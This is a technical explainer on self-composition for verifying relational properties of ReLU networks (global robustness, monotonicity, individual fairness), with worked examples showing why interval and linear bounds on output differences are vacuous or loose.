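# Self-composition of neural networks for relational verification, and why its bounds are imprecise

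## What is a relational property, and how do verifiers bound a network's output?

Neural network verification proves statements about a trained network for every input in some region. Most verification tools check properties of a single run, such as whether inputs from one region always produce outputs in another. Some important properties compare two runs instead. A small change in a sensor reading should move a controller's command only a little, and two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same decision. Self-composition lets existing tools check such properties by treating two copies of the network as one larger network. The translation is exact, but the resulting bounds are often too wide to use because of how the tools compute them.

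### Properties of one run and of two

A feed-forward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the vector a from the previous layer and computes weighted sums z = Wa + b, where training fixes the weights W and the offsets b. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each coordinate, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. Each coordinate is a neuron. The last layer usually has no ReLU. The trained network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors, and a run is one evaluation of f.

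The property that researchers have studied most is robustness, usually in its local form. Take a reference input c, say a photograph that the network labels "dog". The network is locally robust at c with radius ε if

for all x with ‖x − c‖∞ ≤ ε: class(f(x)) = class(f(c)).

The norm ‖x − c‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so for an image the condition lets every pixel become brighter or darker by up to ε. Because the reference c is fixed and its label is known from the start, running the network once, on x, is enough to check whether a suspected violation changes the label from "dog" (Boetius and Leue, 2023, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*).

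A relational property compares two or more runs of the same network. Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2024), in *Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it generally as a requirement that whenever k inputs jointly satisfy a condition Φ, their k outputs jointly satisfy a condition Ψ. Researchers in program verification call such properties hyperproperties, and call the common kind, in which two runs are enough to show a violation, 2-safety properties.

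Global robustness is the standard example. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, motivate it with adaptive cruise control, where similar surroundings should not produce drastically different control actions. Let Ω be a box of possible inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and let f now stand for a single output of the network. Then f is globally robust if

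for all x, x′ in Ω: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

Neither input is a fixed reference here, since both range over the whole of Ω. The property limits the change in a score to δ, rather than requiring nearby inputs to get the same label, because any classifier that uses two labels on Ω has a boundary between them, and two almost identical inputs can sit on opposite sides of it. Boetius and Leue observe that requiring the same label would force the network to give one answer everywhere. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) keeps the labels but compares only pairs in which the network is highly confident about at least one of the two inputs.

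Monotonicity says that the output must not fall when a chosen input rises. In the house-price example of Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, adding floor area to a house should not lower its predicted price. For a chosen feature i, with the other features equal,

for all x, x′ in Ω: xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

Individual fairness asks that similar people get the same decision. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, measure similarity feature by feature, with a separate tolerance εᵢ for each:

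for all x, x′ in Ω: |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i implies class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

If the tolerance is zero on every feature except the sensitive ones, such as gender or age, the formula requires that changing sensitive features alone must never change the decision. The boundary problem returns if a continuous feature such as income has a positive tolerance.

No single run can violate any of these three properties, because a constant network could produce the same run, and constant networks are globally robust, monotone and fair. If the price model returns 300,000 for some house, for example, so would a network that returns 300,000 for every house. Showing that the model violates monotonicity takes a second run, for example one that returns 290,000 for a house that is identical except for ten more square metres. The search for counterexamples therefore covers pairs of inputs, which have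 twice as many coordinates as a single input.

### Sound bounds, and two kinds of verifier

Testing cannot prove any of these properties, because even a small box contains infinitely many inputs. Verifiers instead compute bounds. An interval [L, U] is a sound bound on an output over a region if the output lies in [L, U] for every input in the region. A sound bound may be wider than the output's true range. If the whole interval lies inside the permitted range, the property holds. If part of it lies outside that range, either the network violates the property or the bound is loose, and the interval alone is not enough to determine which.

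Albarghouthi illustrates this with two class scores. If a verifier bounds the first score by [0.1, 0.2] and the second by [0.3, 0.4], the second score is higher on every input in the region. If the second interval is instead [0.15, 0.4], the two overlap between 0.15 and 0.2, and the proof fails even though the second score may still be higher on every input.

A verifier is sound if it reports "holds" only for properties that do hold. An incomplete sound verifier computes bounds, usually quickly, and returns "unknown" when they are too wide to prove the property. A complete one, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a real counterexample. The verification problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. In 2021 Albarghouthi wrote that exact constraint-solving methods could handle around a hundred thousand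 ReLUs, and approximate methods up to a million neurons.

Branch and bound now combines the two kinds. It runs an incomplete verifier, splits the problem into cases if the bounds are inconclusive, and bounds each case again. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) made the bounding step much faster and reported speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude over versions that solve a linear program for each case. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won this year's annual contest in the field, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The contest penalizes unsoundness heavily. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

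The field has built its tools around single runs, and the contest's specification format reflects this. The older version, VNN-LIB 1.0, could not express a property involving several applications of one network. Version 2.0 removed that restriction only in 2026.

Even a complete verifier normally proves its results for exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a case extremely close to the edge of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the numerical details of execution. This might matter for a bound that only just meets δ, but it hardly matters for one with a comfortable margin.

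### Interval propagation

The simplest way to get a sound bound is to carry a lower and an upper number through the network for each neuron, layer by layer. Three rules are enough:

- **Sum:** [l, u] + [l′, u′] = [l + l′, u + u′]. Adding a constant shifts both ends.
- **Scaling by c:** [cl, cu] if c ≥ 0, and [cu, cl] if c < 0, because a negative factor swaps the ends.
- **ReLU:** [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)], because ReLU never decreases.

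For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. The input of h₁ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The input of h₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1] and −h₂ in [−1, 0]. The sum rule then gives y a range of [−1, 2].

The true range is [0, 1]. For x ≥ 0 the output is (x + 1) − x = 1, and for x < 0 it is x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. The computed interval is sound but three times as wide as the true range. To reach its lower end of −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ is 1, which requires x = −1 and x = 1 at once. Each interval records the range of one neuron but not how neurons vary together. In a starker example from Albarghouthi, the rules bound x + (−x) by [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1], although the answer is always 0. Interval propagation is fast, however, and takes only about as much computation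 as a couple of ordinary runs of the network.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation, the method behind the verifiers DeepPoly and CROWN, bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of earlier neurons. Weighted sums are linear already and lose nothing. The ReLUs are the only obstacle, and often not all of them. Let x be the input of a ReLU neuron and [l, u] a sound range for it. If l ≥ 0, the neuron simply outputs x, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. Such a neuron is stable, and a linear function describes it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: its graph has a bend at zero inside the range, and no single line fits it. The verifier then encloses the graph between two lines:

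αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, from height 0 at x = l to height u at x = u. The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line is valid for any permitted α, because αx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative.

The relaxation gap is the distance between the upper and lower bounds. At x = 0, the true output and the lower line are both 0, but the upper line is at −ul/(u − l). The gap there is 1/2 for the input range [−1, 1] and 5 for [−10, 10], so wider input ranges give looser bounds.

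To bound an output from above, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line, then repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. The upper bound is the largest value of the resulting linear function over the input box, which is easy to compute. A lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged. The verifier gets the ranges [l, u] needed for the lines by first running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

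In the small network above, h₁ is stable and equals x + 1 exactly. The neuron h₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, so αx ≤ h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the lower bound on the output,

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

For the upper bound,

y ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

With α = 0 the result is [0, 2], which has a tighter lower bound than the interval calculation gave. With α = 1 it is [0, 1], the exact range, because the x in h₁ and the x in the bound on h₂ cancel. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a verifier can search for an α that gives tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes step by step.

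A linear program makes the search for α unnecessary. It maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers can find the answer in polynomial time. For a network, the weighted sums supply the equations, and each unstable neuron with input x and output h supplies three inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ x and h ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). Together they form a triangle around the neuron's bent graph. In the example, h₂ ≥ x gives y = x + 1 − h₂ ≤ 1. Every lower line αx is a weighted average of the sides h ≥ 0 and h ≥ x, so for the same ranges [l, u] no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the linear program, but solving it takes considerably more time. The result also depends on the ranges, and Wang and colleagues found that propagation which also tunes the bounds of intermediate layers generally does better than typical linear-programming verifiers.

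According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of a single ReLU. Its bounds for a whole network can still be loose, because the slack of many neurons accumulates. The experiments in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used the best relaxation of this layer-by-layer kind and still failed to get tight bounds on robustness. They examined one network at a time, so their results did not include the extra looseness from a second copy.

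## How does placing copies side by side turn a relational property into an ordinary query?

A standard verifier takes one network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Two runs of f fit this format if a larger network, made of two copies of f side by side, computes both in a single run. The larger network reuses the weights of f, so building it requires no training or approximation.

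### Building the composed network

Suppose f takes n numbers as input and has L layers, with weights W₁, …, W_L and offsets b₁, …, b_L. The composed network takes 2n numbers, the vector x followed by the vector x′. Its first layer has to compute W₁x + b₁ and W₁x′ + b₁ without mixing them. Khedr and Shoukry do this with a block-diagonal matrix, which repeats W₁ along the diagonal and has zeros elsewhere:

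[W₁ 0; 0 W₁] (x, x′) + (b₁, b₁) = (W₁x + b₁, W₁x′ + b₁).

The semicolon separates the upper row of blocks from the lower one. Because of the zero blocks, no connection runs from x to the half that processes x′, or the other way round. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so applying it to the long vector is the same as applying it to each half. The first layer therefore outputs the hidden values of f on x, followed by the hidden values of f on x′. Every later layer repeats the pattern with its own weights and offsets, and after layer L the result is

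F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′)).

Properties that limit a change in the output need one more step, a linear layer with weights [I −I] and no offset, where I is the identity matrix. It subtracts one half from the other:

D(x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′).

If the last layer of f has no ReLU, the subtraction can be merged into it. The merged layer has weights [W_L −W_L] and bias b_L − b_L = 0. The composed network then has the same depth as f and twice as many hidden neurons.

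Khedr and Shoukry end their version with an absolute value, which a network can compute as |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). This is correct but adds two ReLUs per output, both unstable whenever the difference can take either sign. Checking −δ ≤ D(x, x′) ≤ δ directly avoids the extra ReLUs.

### A small example: g(x) = x

A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the example from here on. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

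g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

For positive x, the first term is x and the second is 0. For negative x, the first term is 0 and subtracting the second, −x, leaves x. So g(x) = x everywhere, but a verifier has to work with the two ReLUs, both unstable on [−1, 1].

The weights of g are W₁ = [1; −1] and W₂ = [1 −1], and all offsets are zero. The composed network has two inputs and four hidden neurons, and its output is

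D(x, x′) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x′) + ReLU(−x′).

The property to prove is global robustness with ε = 0.1: whenever |x − x′| ≤ 0.1, the outputs should differ by at most δ. Since g(x) − g(x′) = x − x′, the true output difference ranges over exactly [−0.1, 0.1]. The property therefore holds for δ = 0.1 and fails for anything smaller. Three runs of the composed network show how the four neurons combine:

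| x | x′ | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x′) | ReLU(−x′) | D(x, x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Without the condition |x − x′| ≤ 0.1, the query would allow the pair x = 1 and x′ = −1, whose outputs differ by 2.

### Why the translation is exact

A relational property of two runs holds if the pair (f(x), f(x′)) satisfies a condition Ψ whenever the pair (x, x′) satisfies a condition Φ. The composed network F takes the pair as a single input X = (x, x′) and outputs F(X) = (f(x), f(x′)), so the relational property holds exactly when F(X) satisfies Ψ for every X that satisfies Φ.

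Splitting a vector X of 2n numbers into its first half x and second half x′ matches each X with exactly one pair (x, x′) and each pair with exactly one X, so the two statements cover the same cases. In each case, F(X) = (f(x), f(x′)) by the layer-by-layer construction above, so both statements apply the same condition to the same numbers and are therefore equivalent. Boetius and Leue prove the equivalence for any number of copies, and their proof also uses only the definitions.

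Counterexamples carry over too. If a verifier finds an X that violates the translated property, the two halves of X are inputs to f, and anyone can run f on both to confirm the violation. A complete verifier for ordinary properties is therefore also complete for relational ones, at least in principle, and a sound but incomplete verifier stays sound.

An incomplete verifier's bounds depend on how the composed network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The equivalence, which concerns only the function, therefore does not determine how tight those bounds will be.

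The encoding also loses precision when a property refers to something the solver cannot represent exactly. The confidence condition of Athavale and colleagues, for example, uses softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Their solver, Marabou, handles only piecewise linear functions, so they replace softmax with an approximation. For n classes, they prove that the approximation understates the top probability by at most (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2γ, where γ is the error they allow in approximating the sigmoid curve. This bound is 2γ for two classes and 0.5 + 2γ for ten, which is large for a probability. A single copy with the same softmax layer would have the same error, so it does not come from using two copies.

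### Three queries

Many verifiers search for a violation, and the property holds if they prove that none exists. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) encoded global robustness as such a search, giving their solver Reluplex two copies of the network, the condition relating the inputs, and the negation of the condition on the outputs.

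The table lists the searches for the three properties from the previous section. For fairness, f outputs a single score, and the decision is "yes" if the score is at least 0. A classifier that ends in a sigmoid with a threshold of 0.5 fits this form once the sigmoid is removed, because a sigmoid's output is at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least 0.

| Property | Pairs (x, x′) in Ω to search | Violation |
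|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | −ε ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ ε for every i | f(x) − f(x′) > δ |
| Monotonicity in feature i | xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i | f(x) − f(x′) > 0 |
| Individual fairness | −εᵢ ≤ xᵢ − x′ᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every i | f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0 |

All the input conditions are linear, although many verifiers expect a plain box and need them in another form.

**Global robustness** limits the change in both directions, but the table lists only one because a single search covers both. Swapping x and x′ leaves the input condition unchanged and reverses the sign of the difference, so if some pair gave a difference below −δ, the swapped pair would give one above δ. For a classifier with several scores, Katz and colleagues require the limit to hold for every label, which takes one search per label.

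Monotonicity has no such symmetry, so the direction of the subtraction matters. The formula must also require the other features to be equal. The monotonicity formula that Boetius and Leue print lets them differ, which makes it a far stronger requirement than monotonicity. Two houses with the same floor area but different locations would satisfy the input condition in either order, so their prices would have to be equal. The price could then depend only on floor area.

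**Individual fairness** needs both outputs, because the difference alone does not show whether the decision changed. Scores of 5.1 and 4.9 differ by 0.2, as do scores of 0.1 and −0.1, but only the second pair gives opposite decisions. The query therefore uses F, without the subtraction layer. As before, swapping the inputs covers the case in which x gets "no" and x′ gets "yes". With more than two classes, Athavale and colleagues search separately for each label, looking for a pair in which x receives that label and x′ does not.

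Whether an inequality is strict can matter here too. Khedr and Shoukry use ≤ in their definition of similar people but a strict < in the search. If the tolerance for some feature is zero, as it is for every non-sensitive feature when only gender may change, no pair can satisfy the strict version, so the search would find nothing for any network, fair or not. This is presumably a slip in the formula, but someone who copied it literally would get a vacuous proof of fairness.

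Strict inequalities in the violation column are less dangerous. Marabou accepts only ≤, ≥ and =, so the fairness search has to use f(x′) ≤ 0 instead of f(x′) < 0. If the solver finds no such pair, the property is still proved. It could return a false alarm, a pair where f(x′) is exactly 0, but evaluating the network on that pair would reveal the error.

With VNN-LIB 2.0, users no longer have to build the composed network by hand, but the verification tool still has to analyze both copies.

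### More than two copies

For k runs, the composed network repeats each weight matrix k times along the diagonal and each offset vector k times:

F(x₁, …, x_k) = (f(x₁), …, f(x_k)).

The equivalence proof goes through unchanged, with k parts in place of two halves.

Boetius and Leue construct a small network by hand, without training, and add it after the copies. It computes a single number that is non-negative exactly when the output condition Ψ holds. If Ψ joins several inequalities with "and", the network takes the minimum of their margins, and for "or" it takes the maximum. ReLU can compute both exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). The added network can also receive the original inputs, which it needs for Lipschitz continuity. That property limits the output change to a constant K times the input change, so its margin is K‖x − x′‖ − ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖.

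One of their examples is a fairness property with one copy of the network for each value of a sensitive attribute. If the attribute has five values, five copies process the same person, each with a different value, and all five decisions must agree. Comparing two copies at a time would also be enough, because all five decisions agree if four of them each match the fifth.

Other properties cannot be broken into pairs. Banerjee and colleagues study universal adversarial perturbations, where an attacker adds the same change to all k inputs. The property holds if no single change makes the network misclassify all of them.

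The example uses k = 2. The network computes h₁ = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂) from two inputs i₁ and i₂, and its two class scores are h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₁. The input (14, 11) belongs to the first class and (11, 14) to the second, and the attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 6. The composed network duplicates all 12 variables and all 10 assignments of the original.

If the attacker could perturb each input separately, both attacks would succeed. Adding (−6, 6) to the first input gives (8, 17), where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the network outputs the second class. Adding (6, −6) to the second input gives (17, 8), where h₁ = 9 and h₂ = 0, so the network outputs the first class.

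No single shift (d₁, d₂) misclassifies both inputs. Misclassifying the first requires h₂ > 0, which means 11 + d₂ > 2(14 + d₁), or d₂ > 17 + 2d₁. Since d₁ is at least −6, d₂ must exceed 5, and since d₂ is at most 6, d₁ must be below −5.5. Misclassifying the second requires h₁ > 0, which means 11 + d₁ > 14 + d₂, or d₁ > d₂ + 3. No shift that misclassifies the first input can satisfy this, because its d₁ is negative and its d₂ is positive. Separate robustness checks would report a violation for each input, but the composed query, whose input condition requires the same shift for both, is provably safe.

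### Two different networks with one input

A similar construction compares two networks on the same input. Engineers often compress a trained network, for instance by rounding its weights, and want to know how far the outputs can move. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, call this differential verification. For an original network f and a compressed version f̃ with the same structure, the property is

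for all x in a region X: |f̃(x) − f(x)| < δ.

The composed network has only n inputs here, because both halves take the same x. Its first layer stacks the two weight matrices as [W₁; W̃₁], and later layers are block-diagonal, with Wᵢ in one block and W̃ᵢ in the other. In one example from Paulsen and colleagues, the first hidden neuron of f computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), and its counterpart, with weights rounded to whole numbers, computes ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂).

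Differential verification compares two networks with different weights on the same input. It therefore doesn't check a relational property in the sense used here, which compares runs of one network, as self-composition does with different inputs. In differential verification, the layout of the combined network already forces the inputs to be equal, so the query needs no input-difference constraint. The two problems are still similar because both concern a small difference between two large computations.

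### What the second copy costs

An exact solver can handle ReLUs by fixing each one as active (its input is positive) or inactive, which leaves a linear problem. A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N combinations, and adding a second copy squares this worst case to 2^(2N). Katz and colleagues studied networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that have 300 ReLUs each, so the composed version of one would have 600.

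Practical solvers avoid most of these combinations by proving early that many ReLUs can take only one state. Katz and colleagues found that this works less well for global robustness, because a large input domain leaves more ReLUs undecided than a small neighbourhood of one point does. In 2017 Reluplex could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Solvers have improved a great deal since then, but global robustness still involves both causes of difficulty that Katz and colleagues named, the larger domain and the doubled network.

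### Where the method comes from

Self-composition is older than neural network verification. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition*, used it to show that programs do not leak secrets. They divide a program's inputs and outputs into secret and public ones and check a property called non-interference, which requires that the public outputs do not depend on the secret inputs. In their conference slides, they describe non-interference as a property of any two executions of the program. Self-composition runs the program and then a copy with every variable renamed. If the two copies' public inputs agree at the start, their public outputs must agree at the end, which is an ordinary property of one longer program.

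A year later Terauchi and Aiken, in *Secure Information Flow as a Safety Problem* (2005), tried the method with the automatic program checkers of the time and found that the checkers could not verify many realistic examples efficiently, or at all. For example, a program that adds up a public list in a loop and prints the total is secure because it never touches a secret. In the composed program, one loop runs to completion before its copy begins. To prove that the totals agree, a checker that treats the loops one after the other has to infer exactly what the first loop computed, even though all that matters is that the second loop does the same thing.

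Terauchi and Aiken's remedy was to use a type system to find the parts of the program that depend only on public data. In those parts, the copies advance together so that the checker can compare them along the way. The copies in a composed neural network are already lined up layer by layer, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately does not use that alignment.

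## Why do interval bounds on the output difference ignore how close the inputs are?

The last step of a composed network subtracts one copy's output from the other's. When the inputs are close, the two outputs tend to rise and fall together, so most of their variation cancels in the subtraction. Interval propagation misses this cancellation because it keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each output. This problem is much older than neural network verification and can arise without a network.

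### Subtracting an interval from itself

Let x lie in [−1, 1]. The difference x − x is 0 for every x. The earlier rules for sums and scaling combine into a subtraction rule, [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], which gives

[−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2].

Researchers in interval arithmetic call this the dependency problem. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, give the example of x − x with x in [2, 5], for which the rule returns [−3, 3]. They explain that a subtraction routine receives only the endpoints of the two intervals. Two independent quantities can have the same range, so a sound rule has to cover that case as well as the case where both intervals describe the same quantity. Comba and Stolfi (1993) point out in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* that the result for x − x is always twice as wide as the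 interval for x.

Kearfott notes in *Interval Computations* that each basic interval operation, including subtraction, returns exactly the range of results that its operands can produce when they vary independently. The bounds can become loose when a formula combines several operations. *Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) restates a theorem, published by Ramon Moore in 1966, that interval evaluation gives the exact range if the function is continuous and each variable occurs at most once in its formula. The theorem does not cover x − x, because x occurs twice.

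Paulsen and colleagues give an example closer to the comparison of two networks. Take the functions 2.1x and 2x on [−1, 1]. Their difference is 0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1], but the interval rules give

[−2.1, 2.1] − [−2, 2] = [−4.1, 4.1].

This is 41 times too wide. Paulsen and colleagues attribute the error to the subtraction, and say that addition and scaling lose no accuracy. That is true for this pair of functions, since 2.1x + 2x = 4.1x has exactly the range [−4.1, 4.1]. But in general addition can lose just as much accuracy, as in the earlier example x + (−x). Interval arithmetic loses accuracy when variation in the two terms cancels, and most of it usually does in the output difference of two copies with close inputs.

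### The bound for a composed network

In a composed network, x and x′ are separate variables linked only by the input-difference constraint. Comba and Stolfi explain that interval operations treat their arguments as independent, so if any constraint links the arguments, the result may include combinations that can never occur. This explanation also applies to x and x′.

Interval propagation loses the constraint ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε before the first layer. It starts from a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each input coordinate, and the constraint does not limit any coordinate on its own. For every x in Ω, the pair (x, x) satisfies the constraint, even when ε is 0, so x and x′ can each still be anywhere in Ω. The smallest box that contains all the permitted pairs is therefore Ω × Ω, which is also the box for a query with no constraint.

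The rest follows from the structure of the composed network. Because of the zero blocks in its weight matrices, the intervals in the first copy depend only on Ω and the weights of f. The second copy has the same weights and starts from the same box, so each of its neurons gets the same interval as its counterpart. If the interval for f(x) is [L, U], the interval for f(x′) is [L, U] too, and the last layer gives

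f(x) − f(x′) ∈ [L, U] − [L, U] = [L − U, U − L].

The number ε appears nowhere in this bound. The interval is centred on zero and extends by U − L in each direction.

Merging the subtraction into the last layer of f changes nothing. Suppose neuron j of the last hidden layer lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ] and has weight wⱼ. The output interval of one copy then has width

U − L = Σⱼ |wⱼ| (uⱼ − lⱼ).

If we subtract the hidden neurons first, each difference lies in [lⱼ − uⱼ, uⱼ − lⱼ]. Weighting and adding these intervals gives a bound that extends by the same sum in each direction.

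For the example network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the calculation runs as follows:

| Stage | Copy with input x | Copy with input x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Input | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Weighted sums | x and −x, each in [−1, 1] | x′ and −x′, each in [−1, 1] |
| After ReLU | each in [0, 1] | each in [0, 1] |
| Output | [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] | [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] |

The output-difference bound is [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The calculation is the same whether ε is 0.1 or 0, although the true difference ranges over [−0.1, 0.1] in the first case and is always 0 in the second. The upper end comes from the pair x = 1 and x′ = −1, which lies in the box Ω × Ω but violates the constraint. Without the constraint, [−2, 2] would be exact.

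A different encoding can include ε in the input box. The composed network could take x and a shift d in [−ε, ε] as inputs and compute x′ = x − d in its first layer. Interval propagation then gives a worse bound. For ε = 0.1, x′ gets the interval [−1.1, 1.1], the second copy's output gets the same interval, and the difference bound grows to [−2.1, 2.1]. x now feeds both copies, but the interval rules treat its two occurrences as different variables.

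### Vacuous bounds

The output-difference bound [L − U, U − L] is vacuous, meaning that it follows from the range of a single copy's output. Once a verifier has shown that every output on Ω lies in [L, U], no two outputs can differ by more than U − L, however far apart their inputs are. Analyzing the second copy takes computing time and adds no information. Users can check for this by running the same verifier on one copy and comparing U − L with the bound it reports for the difference.

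A vacuous bound is still sound, and it can prove global robustness if δ is at least U − L, which is 2 for g. Such a proof holds for every ε, however, because δ is so large that even inputs at opposite ends of the input range have outputs that differ by at most δ.

The consequences are worse for monotonicity, which a verifier can prove only with an upper bound of 0 or less on the difference. Interval propagation gives the upper bound U − L, which is 0 only if L = U, meaning the intervals show that f is constant on Ω. Interval propagation on the plain composed network therefore cannot prove monotonicity for any network whose output changes on Ω.

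For individual fairness, the verifier has to rule out pairs with f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0. If it only has the bounds [L, U] on both scores, it can do so only when L ≥ 0 or U < 0, which means the model approves every applicant in Ω or rejects every applicant in Ω. A lender whose model approves some applicants and rejects others could not prove individual fairness this way, whatever the tolerances εᵢ are.

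Paulsen and colleagues found the same limitation when comparing two networks on the same input. They observe that separate output intervals cannot prove even that two identical networks always agree, and they describe the resulting interval for a small two-layer example as "too large to be useful".

### Why exact ranges do not help

An obvious remedy would be a better verifier for each copy. Suppose it were perfect, and returned the smallest and largest values that f takes on Ω, min f and max f. Both exist because f is continuous and Ω is a closed, bounded box. Any sound interval [L, U] for a single copy must contain both values, so L ≤ min f and U ≥ max f, and therefore

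U − L ≥ max f − min f.

A method that bounds the copies separately and then subtracts can thus never prove a bound on the output difference smaller than max f − min f. This is true however the method finds L and U, including by interval propagation, linear programs or complete verifiers, and even if it treats the two copies differently, because each interval must contain the full range of f.

A finer description of each copy's outputs than an interval would not help either. A continuous function on a box takes every value between its minimum and its maximum, so the set of possible outputs is exactly the interval [min f, max f]. Excluding the case in which the first copy outputs max f and the second outputs min f therefore requires information that links the two copies.

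g has minimum −1 and maximum 1, so the best possible bound on the output difference from analyzing the copies separately is [−2, 2]. Interval propagation already gives this bound, so running a complete verifier on each copy would take longer and return the same result.

Let Δ(ε) be the largest value of f(x) − f(x′) over all pairs in Ω with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε. Since f is continuous on a closed box, Δ(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does, while max f − min f does not depend on ε. For g, the best separate bound is 20 times too wide at ε = 0.1 and 200 times too wide at ε = 0.01.

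### Two sources of loss

Real bounds also suffer from the looseness within each copy, which the first section described. For a network whose output is not constant, and with ε above 0, the two losses multiply:

(U − L) / Δ(ε) = [(U − L) / (max f − min f)] × [(max f − min f) / Δ(ε)].

The first factor measures how loose the verifier's bounds on one copy are, and a better verifier can bring it down to 1. The second measures how much imprecision comes from bounding the copies separately. It depends on the network, the region and ε, and improving the single-copy bounds doesn't change it.

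The proportions vary across three small networks on [−1, 1]. The first is the network from the first section, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), and the second is g. The third is a steep step, s(x) = ReLU(20x) − ReLU(20x − 2), which is 0 for negative x, rises to 2 between x = 0 and x = 0.1, and stays at 2. The last three columns give bounds on the output difference for ε = 0.1.

| Network | Interval for one copy | Exact range of one copy | Difference, from intervals | Difference, from exact ranges | True difference |
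|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) | [−1, 2] | [0, 1] | [−3, 3] | [−1, 1] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| g(x) | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| s(x) | [−18, 20] | [0, 2] | [−38, 38] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

For the first network, loose bounds within each copy widen the result by a factor of 3 and bounding the copies separately widens it by another factor of 10, so it is 30 times too wide. For g, the result is 20 times too wide, entirely because the copies are bounded separately. For s, the single-copy interval is 19 times too wide, but bounding the copies separately adds no further error, because the inputs 0 and 0.1 give the outputs 0 and 2.

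Depth tends to increase the loss within a copy. Stolfi and de Figueiredo warn that when the result of one step feeds the next, the overestimation factors of the individual steps tend to multiply. Comba and Stolfi call this an error explosion and illustrate it with the function √(x² − x + 1/2) / √(x² + 1/2). When the function is applied repeatedly, the starting values they plot approach a single constant, about 0.559, yet the computed intervals grow wider. Each layer of a network also feeds its result to the next, so in a deep network the loss within each copy may well be the larger of the two losses. Better single-copy bounds then help, but only until U − L has come down to max f − min f.

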